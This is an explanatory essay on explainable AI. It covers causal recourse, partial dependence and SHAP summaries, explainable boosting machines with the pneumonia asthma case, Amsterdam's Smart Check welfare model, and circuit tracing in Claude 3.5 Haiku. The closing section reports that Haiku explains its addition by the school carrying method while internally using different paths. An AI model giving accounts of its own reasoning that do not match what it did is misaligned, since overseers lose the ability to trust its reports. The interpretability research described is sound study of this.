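Observing who lives in district 1 is different from moving people there. Its residents have a mean score of 70 in both worlds. If everyone moved to district 1, the town's mean score would rise from 50 to 70 in the jobs world but stay at 50 in the rent world.

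A prediction about Ana in particular takes three steps, which Karimi lists as abduction, action and prediction. Abduction means working out her background variables from what is known about her, including that she has savings. Action means making the intervention, and prediction means recalculating everything that depends on it. Ana and Ben get different scores after the same move because of the abduction step.

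### Recourse as an intervention

Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera made interventions the basis of recourse in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020). Instead of looking for the nearest approved application, they look for an action that leads to approval once its effects have worked through the causal equations. As a search, this means minimising

cost of the action, provided that f(the person's inputs after the action) leads to approval

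Karimi gives the example of a borrower who learns that she would have got a loan if she had more education. Studying for a degree would also make her older and probably change her salary. A search that treats education, age and salary as independent can produce advice that is impossible to follow, or that fails because its side effects cancel its benefit.

It can also miss advice that would work. In the jobs world, moving may be much easier for Ana than finding a well-paid job while she lives in district 0. An ordinary counterfactual search would never suggest moving alone, because changing only the district entry leaves her score at 40. The plausible counterfactual does include both a high income and district 1, but it seems to give her two tasks when she would need to do only one. In the jobs world, her income would rise after she moved, and in the rent world, she would move after raising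 her income.

*Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) emphasises that methods such as DiCE get their answers by querying the trained model. It compares them with counterfactuals in the sense of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed structural causal models. The two are easy to confuse because they share a name, but DiCE's counterfactuals describe what the model would output for a different application form, while Pearl's describe what would have happened if something in the world had been different.

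Usually nobody knows the true causal equations. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) takes a probabilistic approach. If Ana thinks there is a 30% chance that she lives in the jobs world, moving has a 30% chance of getting her the loan. Raising her income would work in either world, so the uncertainty affects only the advice to move. She might still choose to move if it cost her little and a better-paid job were out of reach.

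### Advice that people act on

Correct advice can stop working when a lender retrains its model, but Mothilal and colleagues assume that the model stays the same. If the next version gave 35 points for a high income instead of 40, Ana would still get the loan with 75 points. Ben would have 55, and the lender would refuse him even though he had done exactly what it suggested.

Applicants can cause such a change by following the advice. Suppose many take a second job only for the month in which the lender records their income. Their scores rise by 40 points, but they are hardly more able to repay a loan over several years, and some default. When the lender retrains the model on their records, a high income predicts repayment less well than before and earns fewer points.

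König and colleagues argue in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) that advice should improve the outcome the model is meant to predict as well as the prediction. For a lender, this means recommending a lasting rise in income over a temporary one, even if both produce the same score today. Such advice is also more likely to still work after the model is retrained, because the people who follow it go on to repay their loans.

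This standard is demanding because an adviser who wants to improve repayment as well as the score needs to know what causes people to repay, in addition to how an action affects the model's inputs. The lender's formula does not show those causes. The standard also serves the lender's interest in accurate predictions as well as the borrower's interest in getting a loan. Ana might reasonably want to know every legal way to reach 60 points.

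### Whether every explanation needs a causal model

Karimi goes beyond recourse and argues that all explainable AI is "causality in disguise". He poses six questions, two each about the data, the model and its decisions. He defines an answer as accurate and complete if it exactly matches what the true structural causal model predicts. Under his sufficiency theorem, anyone with full access to that model could answer all six questions, and under his necessity theorem, anyone with a different causal model would get at least one wrong.

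Necessity follows almost immediately from his setup. He assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions, and he defines the right answer as the true model's answer, so every other model must get at least one question wrong. He claims more than this at the start of his proof, where he says that nobody can answer the six questions without the true model. Someone who lives in the rent world but believes in the jobs world will be wrong about moving, but can still correctly describe how the lender's formula turns entries into a score.

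Karimi anticipates the charge that his argument is circular. He replies that he is defining an ideal, like the Bayes optimal classifier, which is the best predictor anyone could build in principle. Researchers rarely have that classifier either, but they can measure their progress against it. This is a good defence of having an ideal but a weaker defence of this particular one. People agreed on how to count a classifier's errors before they defined the classifier that makes the fewest, but researchers in this field disagree about what counts as an accurate explanation.

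The sufficiency theorem assumes that there are no unmeasured confounders, hidden factors that influence two or more of the variables. Family wealth could be one. If it determined both where people live and what they earn, and neither affected the other, the lender's table would look exactly as it does now. An analyst who ruled out hidden factors would have to choose between the jobs world and the rent world, and both would be wrong. An analyst who chose the jobs world would advise Ana to move to district 1, which would not raise her income. One who chose the rent world would give her the right advice about moving, but would wrongly predict that a rise in income would take her to district 1.

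In principle, the assumption is not very restrictive, because the true causal model could include family wealth as one of its variables. Finding that model using real data is harder, as Karimi acknowledges. He adds that the amount of data required can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and that even unlimited data may fit several causal models equally well, as it does here. He recommends using knowledge of the subject to build approximate models, and testing how much the conclusions change when the assumptions do. In Ana's town, a record of what happened to low-income people who moved for unrelated reasons would be more informative than any number of loan applications.

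Karimi's case is weakest for questions about the model alone. To find out what the lender's formula does with a different district, Ana only needs to change that entry and run the formula. Hidden factors cannot interfere, because she sets the entry herself. Yet in his proof, Karimi warns that hidden factors could affect both the model's inputs and its outputs, as if the analyst could only observe past inputs and outputs.

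His partial answer is that a model can itself be a causal system. In a neural network, the input serves as the background variables, and an equation computes each layer from earlier ones. He uses this causal model for questions about the network's internal workings, and a causal model of the world for questions about bias in its surroundings. This makes his claim that explanations are causal easier to accept, but the lender's formula already provides the causal model Ana needs, so she doesn't need one of the town.

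Karimi also criticises LIME for testing unrealistic inputs. Avoiding them requires knowing which combinations of inputs occur. The same combinations occur in the jobs world and the rent world, so knowing the direction of cause and effect would not change which altered applications are realistic.

He accepts that explanations without a causal basis may be enough to detect patterns, biases or anomalies, and that how much causal knowledge someone needs depends on what they want to do. Wachter and colleagues had defended their method on similar grounds. They doubted that companies could build accurate causal models and convey them to the public, and pointed out that a counterfactual can also help people find errors in their data. If a clerk had mistakenly recorded Ana's income as low, telling her that she would have got the loan with a high income would show her which entry to correct. The correction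 would raise her score to 80 in both the jobs world and the rent world.

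## Describing a whole model, from pneumonia risk to welfare checks

Ana and Ben each need to know what a model did with one application, but a regulator, or a hospital choosing a risk model, needs to know how the model treats everyone. When a model has dozens of inputs, people use global summaries, which reduce its behaviour over a population to a curve, a ranking or a simpler model. These summaries always lose some information, and two models small enough to check by hand show what can be lost.

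### Average curves and individual curves

One such summary is the partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. To calculate a point on its curve, give everyone in the population the same value of the feature, leave their other entries alone, run the model on all of them and average the outputs:

partial dependence at value v = average over all people of f(v, that person's other entries)

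In the loan model, the curve for income runs from 30 (the average of 20 and 40) to 70 (the average of 60 and 80). The curve for savings runs from 40 to 60, and the curve for district is flat at 50.

The flat curve is correct because the formula does not contain district. Yet the lender approves nobody in district 0 and everybody in district 1. Partial dependence does not show this because it pairs each district with everyone's income, including incomes that nobody there has. Counting the approvals in each district shows the gap. A lender who showed a regulator only the flat curve would describe the formula accurately but omit that everyone in district 0 is rejected.

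A feature that the model uses can also have a flat curve. Suppose the model is f = a × b, where each input is −1 or 1 and all four combinations are equally common. If we set a = 1 for everyone, half the outputs are 1 and half are −1, so the average is 0. The average is also 0 if we set a = −1 for everyone, and the same goes for b. Both curves are flat, although changing either input always reverses the output's sign.

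Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves reveal this because they leave out the averaging and draw one line per person:

individual curve at value v = f(v, this person's other entries)

As a increases, the output rises from −1 to 1 for people with b = 1 and falls from 1 to −1 for people with b = −1. In the loan model, all the individual curves for income are parallel and rise by 40, so the average curve has the same slope as each person's. Curves that are not parallel show that the effect of one feature depends on another, which statisticians call an interaction.

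### Staying close to real applicants

Partial dependence and individual curves both run the model on people who may not exist. Suppose applicants are split equally into ten income bands and live in ten districts, with everyone in band 1 living in district 1, everyone in band 2 in district 2, and so on. Suppose the model gives 4 points per income band, plus 100 points to anyone whose income band and district are more than five apart. No real applicant gets the 100 points, which stand in for the arbitrary scores a neural network might give to inputs unlike its training data.

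For real applicants, the score rises steadily from 4 to 40. But the partial dependence curve starts at 44 in band 1, falls to 20 in band 5 and climbs to 80 in band 10, because it includes impossible applicants such as someone in band 10 who lives in district 1.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most such inputs by changing the feature in small steps and using only people who are already near each step:

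rise over a step = average, over people near the step, of f(upper value, other entries) − f(lower value, other entries)

The curve is the running total of these rises, usually shifted to average zero. For the step from band 9 to band 10, the method uses only applicants in those two bands, so their income and district are never more than one apart. Each step adds 4 points, so the curve is a straight line.

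In the original loan model, income has only two values, so ALE's single step covers the whole range and it has to use impossible applicants too. It also averages, so it gives flat curves for a × b.

### Rankings of features

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when one column of its data is shuffled among the applicants:

importance of a feature = error after shuffling its column − error before

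The error usually measures how far the model's outputs are from real outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid. The ranking then shows how much each feature helps the model predict those outcomes. To measure how much the scores themselves depend on each feature, one can instead compare the scores after shuffling with the model's original scores. Shuffling income changes the income of half the loan applicants and moves their scores by 40 points, so the average squared error rises from 0 to 800. Shuffling savings raises it to 200, and shuffling district leaves it at 0.

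Features that carry the same information can make such a ranking misleading. If the lender's formula gave 20 points each for income, district and savings, every real applicant would have the same score as before. But all three features would have an importance of 200, even though income and district together are still worth twice as many points as savings. Shuffling income and district together, so that each pair of values stays matched, would show their greater combined importance by raising the error to 800.

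Another common ranking averages each feature's absolute SHAP values over the population. The independent version, which fills in missing entries without regard to the others, gives averages of 20 for income, 10 for savings and 0 for district. The conditional version gives 10 for all three. A chart labelled only "SHAP importance" could therefore show district as irrelevant or as equal in importance to income.

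| Summary | Income | Savings | District | a in a × b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 30 to 70 | 40 to 60 | flat at 50 | flat at 0 |
| Individual curves | all rise by 40 | all rise by 20 | all flat | half rise by 2, half fall by 2 |
| Accumulated local effects | rise by 40 | rise by 20 | flat | flat |
| Permutation importance | 800 | 200 | 0 | 2 |
| Average SHAP size, independent | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
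| Average SHAP size, conditional | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |

The average curves are flat for a × b. Both kinds of ranking still show that a matters, but only the individual curves show how.

### Imitating the model with a tree

A global surrogate is a simple model, often a shallow decision tree, fitted to a complex model's outputs over the whole population. People usually judge it by how closely it matches those outputs. For the loan model, a tree with a single split on income reproduces every decision and accounts for 80% of the variation in scores. With a second level of splits, on savings, the tree matches the scores exactly.

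A tree that splits on district instead of income matches the model's predictions just as well. A surrogate can therefore reproduce the model's prediction for everyone in the population and still split on a feature the model doesn't use.

Surrogate trees can also miss interactions. A two-level tree reproduces a × b exactly, but the usual fitting algorithm adds one split at a time. Because the first split alone doesn't improve the fit, the algorithm may stop there.

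People often expect these summaries to show more than they can. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who hand over a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have explained the model, while the people who make the decisions want to know how the prediction would change under a feasible intervention. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows that treating the ranking as an answer to that question can be dangerous, even when everyone can read the model.

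### Additive models

That model belonged to a family called generalized additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the results:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve learned in training. The link function g adapts the sum to the task. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the sum is usually the logarithm of the odds, which a fixed formula converts into a probability.

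The loan formula is a simple additive model. If we shift each term so that it averages zero over the population, the constant is 50, income contributes −20 or +20, and savings contribute −10 or +10. Ana gets −20 for income and +10 for savings, which equal her SHAP values in the independent version. In any additive model, the individual curves for a feature are parallel, so partial dependence recovers the shape of the model's curve exactly.

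A plain additive model cannot represent the product of two features, x₁ × x₂. Researchers therefore add terms for selected pairs of features, f(x₁, x₂), which they can display as heat maps. The resulting model is called a GA²M. It is still readable if there are few pairs, but it cannot capture an interaction among three features.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a fast version of the GA²M. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues at Microsoft released it as free software in *InterpretML* (2019). Training builds each curve from many small decision trees. It fits a tree to one feature, uses that tree to correct a small part of the remaining error, then moves to the next feature, cycling through all the features repeatedly. Because each correction is tiny, the order of the features hardly matters. The finished model is a set of lookup tables whose entries anyone can add up.

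This procedure tends to split credit among features that carry the same information. Applied to the loan applicants' scores, it would give about 20 points each to income and district, since each would correct half the error. The curves would then show that the model used district, but not whether it needed to.

### The asthma curve

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.) But another system, which learned readable rules, had produced a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely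 to die.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the rule was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have denied them that treatment.

Suppose intensive care reduces an asthma patient's risk from 25% to 8%, and the average patient's risk is 11%. A model trained on hospital records would correctly predict 8%. A doctor deciding whether to send the patient home needs to know the 25% risk without intensive care, but the records contain hardly any asthma patients who were sent home. Similarly, observing who lives in district 1 doesn't show what would happen if people were moved there.

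Testing the model on new patients would not expose the problem, because their hospitals treated them in the same way. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) points out that predicting such patterns makes a model more accurate on test data. Caruana considers the same model good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. That makes sense, since an insurer mostly wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they normally get.

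The researchers in the 1990s decided against the neural networks and used logistic regression, which was less accurate. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight. They knew ways to fix the asthma problem in the neural networks too, such as retraining them without the asthma column, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get unusually aggressive treatment, which would make pregnancy appear to lower the risk.

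Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA²M on 9,847 patients from one of the old datasets and tested it on another 4,352. The model had 46 terms for single features and 10 for pairs. The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a visible curve. They proposed either deleting the asthma term or having experts redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Because each term averages zero over the training patients, deleting one barely changes the overall level of predicted risk.

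Neither repair recovers the missing information. Deleting the term treats asthma as neutral, although Caruana and colleagues state that it greatly raises the risk for patients who are not in hospital. Anyone redrawing the curve has to use medical knowledge to decide how far to raise it. Retraining without the asthma column could be worse than deleting the term, because the effect might shift to related features such as wheezing. Similarly, if the lender retrained its model without income, the 40 points would shift to district.

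In the other curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. The curve for heart rate was strangely flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. They found no heart rates recorded in that range, apparently because staff had entered every normal heart rate as 0. The risk also jumped at age 67, and the researchers guessed that this might be because many patients had retired at around 65 and their activity or health insurance had changed.

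The team also trained a GA²M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The model used 3,956 features and had more than 4,000 terms, too many to discuss every curve, so they showed the six largest terms for each of three patients. Checking every step of the addition for those patients would still give a reader little idea of how the model treated everyone else.

### Whether to explain black boxes at all

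Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should design readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She warns that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm to society. She gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision where readable models might replace black boxes.

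*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes a similar case. Machine learning developed around tasks like recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements, where an occasional error does little harm, but a single error in a high-stakes decision may be unacceptable. The paper argues that it is unclear whether such decisions ever require a black box, and that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model.

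The pneumonia case supports Rudin, but not decisively, because a partial dependence plot for asthma would probably have shown the same pattern in a neural network if someone had thought to draw it. The stronger argument for the readable model is that it consists entirely of its 56 terms, so someone who has examined them all has seen everything it can do. With a neural network, a person could examine 46 partial dependence plots and still miss an interaction like a × b, for example if asthma raised the risk for young patients and lowered it for old ones.

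Being able to read a model also doesn't guarantee that it makes sense. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) notes that experts may be unable to justify an EBM's curves from their knowledge of the subject. It proposes training the most accurate model first and then letting experts remove or add terms, and acknowledges that this may reduce accuracy. The asthma repair would probably also reduce accuracy on ordinary test data, because it removes a pattern that helps predict who dies under current care.

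Rudin's case is easiest to accept if readable models are about as accurate as opaque ones. On the pneumonia data, the GA²M had an AUC of 0.858, ahead of a random forest (0.846), which combines many decision trees, and logistic regression (0.843). On the data about returning patients, it was within 0.001 of the best method. Nori and colleagues compared methods on five more datasets:

| Dataset | EBM | XGBoost | Random forest | Logistic regression |
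|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.916 | 0.870 | 0.890 | 0.895 |
| Breast cancer | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Telecom customers leaving | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.804 |
| Adult income | 0.928 | 0.922 | 0.903 | 0.907 |
| Credit card fraud | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.950 | 0.979 |

The EBM matched or beat XGBoost, a popular and accurate method that combines many decision trees, on four of the five datasets. But the EBM's own developers ran the comparison, and they left every method on its default settings. LightGBM, another method, scored only 0.685 on the fraud data, so settings can matter more than whether a model is readable. The heart disease data covered only 303 patients, too few to draw strong conclusions from the EBM's lead there.

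More recent papers mostly repeat this finding instead of testing it again. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which EBMs performed about as well as XGBoost, and *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) cites earlier work for the same conclusion. The evidence is fairly good for tables with a few dozen meaningful columns, such as a lender's records, but it does not extend to photographs or raw text.

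### When a model counts as readable

Rudin's advice also requires some way to tell whether a model is readable. Lipton's test, whether a person could work through every calculation in a reasonable time, depends mostly on size. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a more detailed one. They draw a model as a network of operations and divide it into parts. For each part, someone has to supply a hypothesis about what it does and evidence that the hypothesis is true, such as a derivation or an experiment in which they remove the part. The model passes if these explanations meet two conditions:

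- Structural coverage means that they account for every part of the model.
- Compositional coverage means that they also account for every way the parts combine.

The loan model passes easily, since anyone can state what each part of its formula does and that the parts add up. A linear formula with 10,000 features also achieves structural coverage, since each feature has its own weight, but knowing that all 10,000 parts add up does not help anyone understand the total. Merry and colleagues think such a model could pass if its features fell into meaningful groups, such as demographics and laboratory results, but would otherwise probably fail.

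They expect most dense neural networks to fail the test because every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, leaving no natural boundaries between parts. Even a network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections, which form about 10¹⁰¹ possible subsets. That is too many to check one by one, though a more selective search might still find meaningful parts. The test is also only a sufficient condition, so a model that fails it may still be explainable.

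As a demonstration, Merry and colleagues explained PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. PREDICT has 12 predictors and 3 interactions. Their explanation has one annotation for each predictor, four that combine predictors into groups such as demographics and biomarkers, and one for the whole model. They wrote it for academics who work with predictive models, and a patient would need a different version. The test is therefore more rigorous than intuition, but it still depends on someone's judgement of what a given audience understands.

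Merry and colleagues also stress that a model can be inherently explainable and wrong, because the evidence only has to show what the model does. The pneumonia model could pass their test with the asthma curve still in place, because the explanation would correctly show that asthma lowers the predicted risk.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

From 2019, Amsterdam developed a readable model, Smart Check, for the high-stakes decision of which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and sometimes visit applicants' homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of real problems. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) presents transparency and explainability as ways to reduce the harm models can do.

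Amsterdam's Smart Check was an EBM with 15 features, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports' account of an audit by journalists. It sent applications with a risk score above 0.56 for investigation. Its inputs included an applicant's assets, number of registered addresses and earlier benefits, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by journalists from the same collaboration. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

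To measure bias, the city had to decide which errors to compare. Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | flagged ÷ everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ people with sound applications | 25.86% | 43.88% |
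| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the last is worse for Dutch applicants. No adjustment could have made all four equal. The false positive share equals the share flagged times the false discovery rate, and also the false positive rate times the share of sound applications. So if the first two measures and the last were the same for both groups, the false positive rates could match only if both groups had the same share of sound applications or the model flagged no sound applications. The table implies that about 53% of the Dutch applications were sound, compared with 40% of the others.

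The city chose to equalise the false positive share across groups, so that needless investigations would burden each group equally. It ran the first model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be false positives than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. Caseworkers had the opposite biases, against women and Dutch nationals.

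The city then reweighted the training data. It gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones among past applications that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among sound applications. After retraining, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. But full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened.

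In 2023 the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse Reports dates this pilot to June to August, while the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed, so that women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. If the model wrongly flagged only about 200 people, a gap of 22% could easily be due to chance, but the city still had no evidence that the model was fair.

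Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. His team wanted to continue testing for about another year. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also mentions political pressure and says the whole project ended in autumn 2024.

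Because the model was readable, officials and outsiders could see what each input contributed to a score. These contributions are added together, so anyone with the applicants' data could also calculate exactly how much of the difference between two groups' average scores comes from each input. In the loan model, the 40-point gap between the districts comes entirely from income. The same calculation would be a good way to find an input that stands in for nationality.

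Other parts of the audit did not depend on the model being readable. The journalists invented an applicant and examined how the model scored them, which is possible with any model one can run. The bias measurements required only the model's decisions, the applicants' nationalities and the results of investigations, so they would also have worked for a black box. The model had no curve for nationality that could have shown the problem, because nationality was not an input, just as district is not an input to the loan formula.

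The most likely reason for the excess of investigations also lay outside the formula. More than half the training examples deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that this difference made the threshold of 0.56 too low, which the city could have corrected by raising it. The journalists found the reversed bias harder to explain. Its causes could include who applied that summer and how investigators judged the applications, which the city admitted was subjective.

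Reading the model could not show whether the city should score applicants at all. The Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients and their advocates, had persuaded the city to remove inputs such as age. In March 2022 it still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. After the pilot, the city went back to caseworkers, despite the biases it had measured in their decisions. By June 2025 it had several times postponed a promised report on those biases.

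## Looking inside a language model that adds two numbers

Amsterdam's officials could look up how much each of Smart Check's 15 features added to a risk score. A large language model has no such list to consult, even for a task as simple as adding two numbers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They worked at Anthropic, the AI company that made this small commercial model, so they could examine and change its internal parts.

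### Two accounts of one sum

They found separate paths working in parallel. One path adds rough values of 36 and 59 and gets a sum near 92. Another works out that the last digit is 5, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be a few units off without changing the answer, since the next closest number that ends in 5 is 85. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper that explains the method, also describes a third path of intermediate precision.

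The researchers then asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. They also traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found that it had used the same internal parts as before, so it had not switched to the school method.

The written account is partly right. The model has memorised the sums of single digits, and it uses 6 + 9 to get the final 5. The written account also includes carrying a 1, but the researchers found that the model estimates the size of the sum instead. Anyone who follows the school method will get 95, so it justifies the answer, but it does not describe how the model reached it.

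Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to write explanations by imitating those in its training text, but it learned to add through adjustments to its weights that made its answers more accurate. Human explanations of addition would teach it to describe carrying even if it adds by another method.

The question "How did you get 95?" therefore has two answers, one from the model's own explanation and one from examining its internal parts. The second isn't necessarily right, because it depends on several steps that can each go wrong.

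### Concept vectors

TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, was an early way to describe a network's internal activity in human terms. To test whether stripes matter to a network's zebra score, researchers first find the direction in the network's activity that corresponds to stripes. They run striped and random pictures through the network, record the activity of every unit in one layer, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of recordings. The concept vector for stripes is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the recordings from striped pictures.

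For each zebra picture, TCAV then multiplies the score's gradient by the concept vector, unit by unit, and adds the products. In a layer with two units, a gradient of (5, −1) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8) give 3 − 0.8 = 2.2, so a little more "stripe" would raise the zebra score.

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of and collected examples for. Few people would have thought to test for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". Later methods search for the directions automatically, and people then work out what each direction means.

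### Sparse features

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret neurons one at a time. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across many neurons.

Suppose two neurons represent three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The first neuron helps represent two concepts, so its activity alone is hard to interpret. The activity (1, 0) could mean that only the first concept is present, with strength 1. It could also mean that all three are present, with strengths 2, 1 and 1, since these add up to (1, 0). If most concepts are absent most of the time, the first interpretation is more likely.

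A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns such directions, called features, from recordings of a model's activity. It approximates the activity x as

x ≈ z₁ × d₁ + z₂ × d₂ + …

where each d is a direction and each z is the strength of that feature. In the standard version, training minimises

squared error of the approximation + λ × sum of the strengths

The second term makes the autoencoder represent each recording with few active features. Researchers then label each feature by reading passages in which it is active.

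Feature labels can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues first labeled the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" as "the sum ends in 5", based on what followed it in the text examples. They could correct the label by running all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. There is no complete list of cases for checking a feature that seems to represent a harmful request.

### Attribution graphs

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models like Haiku have attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output instead of reproducing its input, and a feature can contribute to the output of many later layers. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million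 features, of which about 235 were active at an average token.

To study one prompt, the researchers take five steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record where its attention layers look and how far the transcoder's output is from that of each MLP.
2. Build a replacement model for this prompt alone. It keeps the recorded attention patterns fixed and adds each gap back in as an "error node".
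3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, which is its activity multiplied by the weight connecting them.
4. Remove the parts with little influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. Group related features by hand and label the groups.

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from the prompt to the output. In the graph for 36 + 59, features for a last digit of 6 and a last digit of 9 feed a "6 + 9" feature, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5.

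The model needs the intermediate step, features for particular combinations such as "6 + 9", before it can have a feature for the sum. A feature becomes active when its total input passes a threshold. One that got its input directly from the two numbers could not respond to every pair that adds up to 5 and to no others. It would have to respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its inputs for these two problems add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same numbers occur in the same positions. If the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are both above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be too, so the feature would also respond to a wrong sum.

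The replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on the chosen prompt only because the error nodes make up the difference, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a set of hypotheses, which they test on the original model.

### Changing an internal part

Interventions on internal parts can reveal differences that no test of inputs and outputs could. Suppose two tiny networks calculate the loan score, each with two internal units:

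- Network A has one unit equal to income and another equal to savings. The score is 20 + 40 × first unit + 20 × second unit.
- Network B has one unit equal to income plus savings and another equal to income. The score is 20 + 20 × first unit + 20 × second unit.

Both networks give the same score as the lender's formula for every possible application. But if we force the first unit to 0 while running Ana's application, her score stays at 40 in network A and falls to 20 in network B.

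Changing a feature, like changing one entry on a loan application, tests for a causal effect on the output. A feature that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 could be a by-product that the model never uses, as district is in the loan data. If changing the feature changes the answer while the input stays the same, the feature's direction is a cause of the model's answer.

For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features in the original model to the negative of their normal activity. Suppressing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for rough size disrupted the estimate but not the last-digit path. These results are good evidence that the paths are separate. The exact answers are harder to interpret, because when the researchers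 suppressed "ends in 9", the model answered 91, though by the same logic it should have answered 92, from 6 + 6.

In a second experiment, Lindsey and colleagues tested the "6 + 9" feature outside arithmetic. It was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

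The interventions are still fairly crude. The researchers usually changed several features at once, often to values far outside their normal range, and reported the layers where the effect was largest. They also kept attention fixed. In broader tests, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later.

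### What the replacement model leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes, and even in those cases they think they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The graph shows what information attention moves but not why, and this is its largest omission. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature near option B in the prompt. It didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year, which was the step that most needed explaining.

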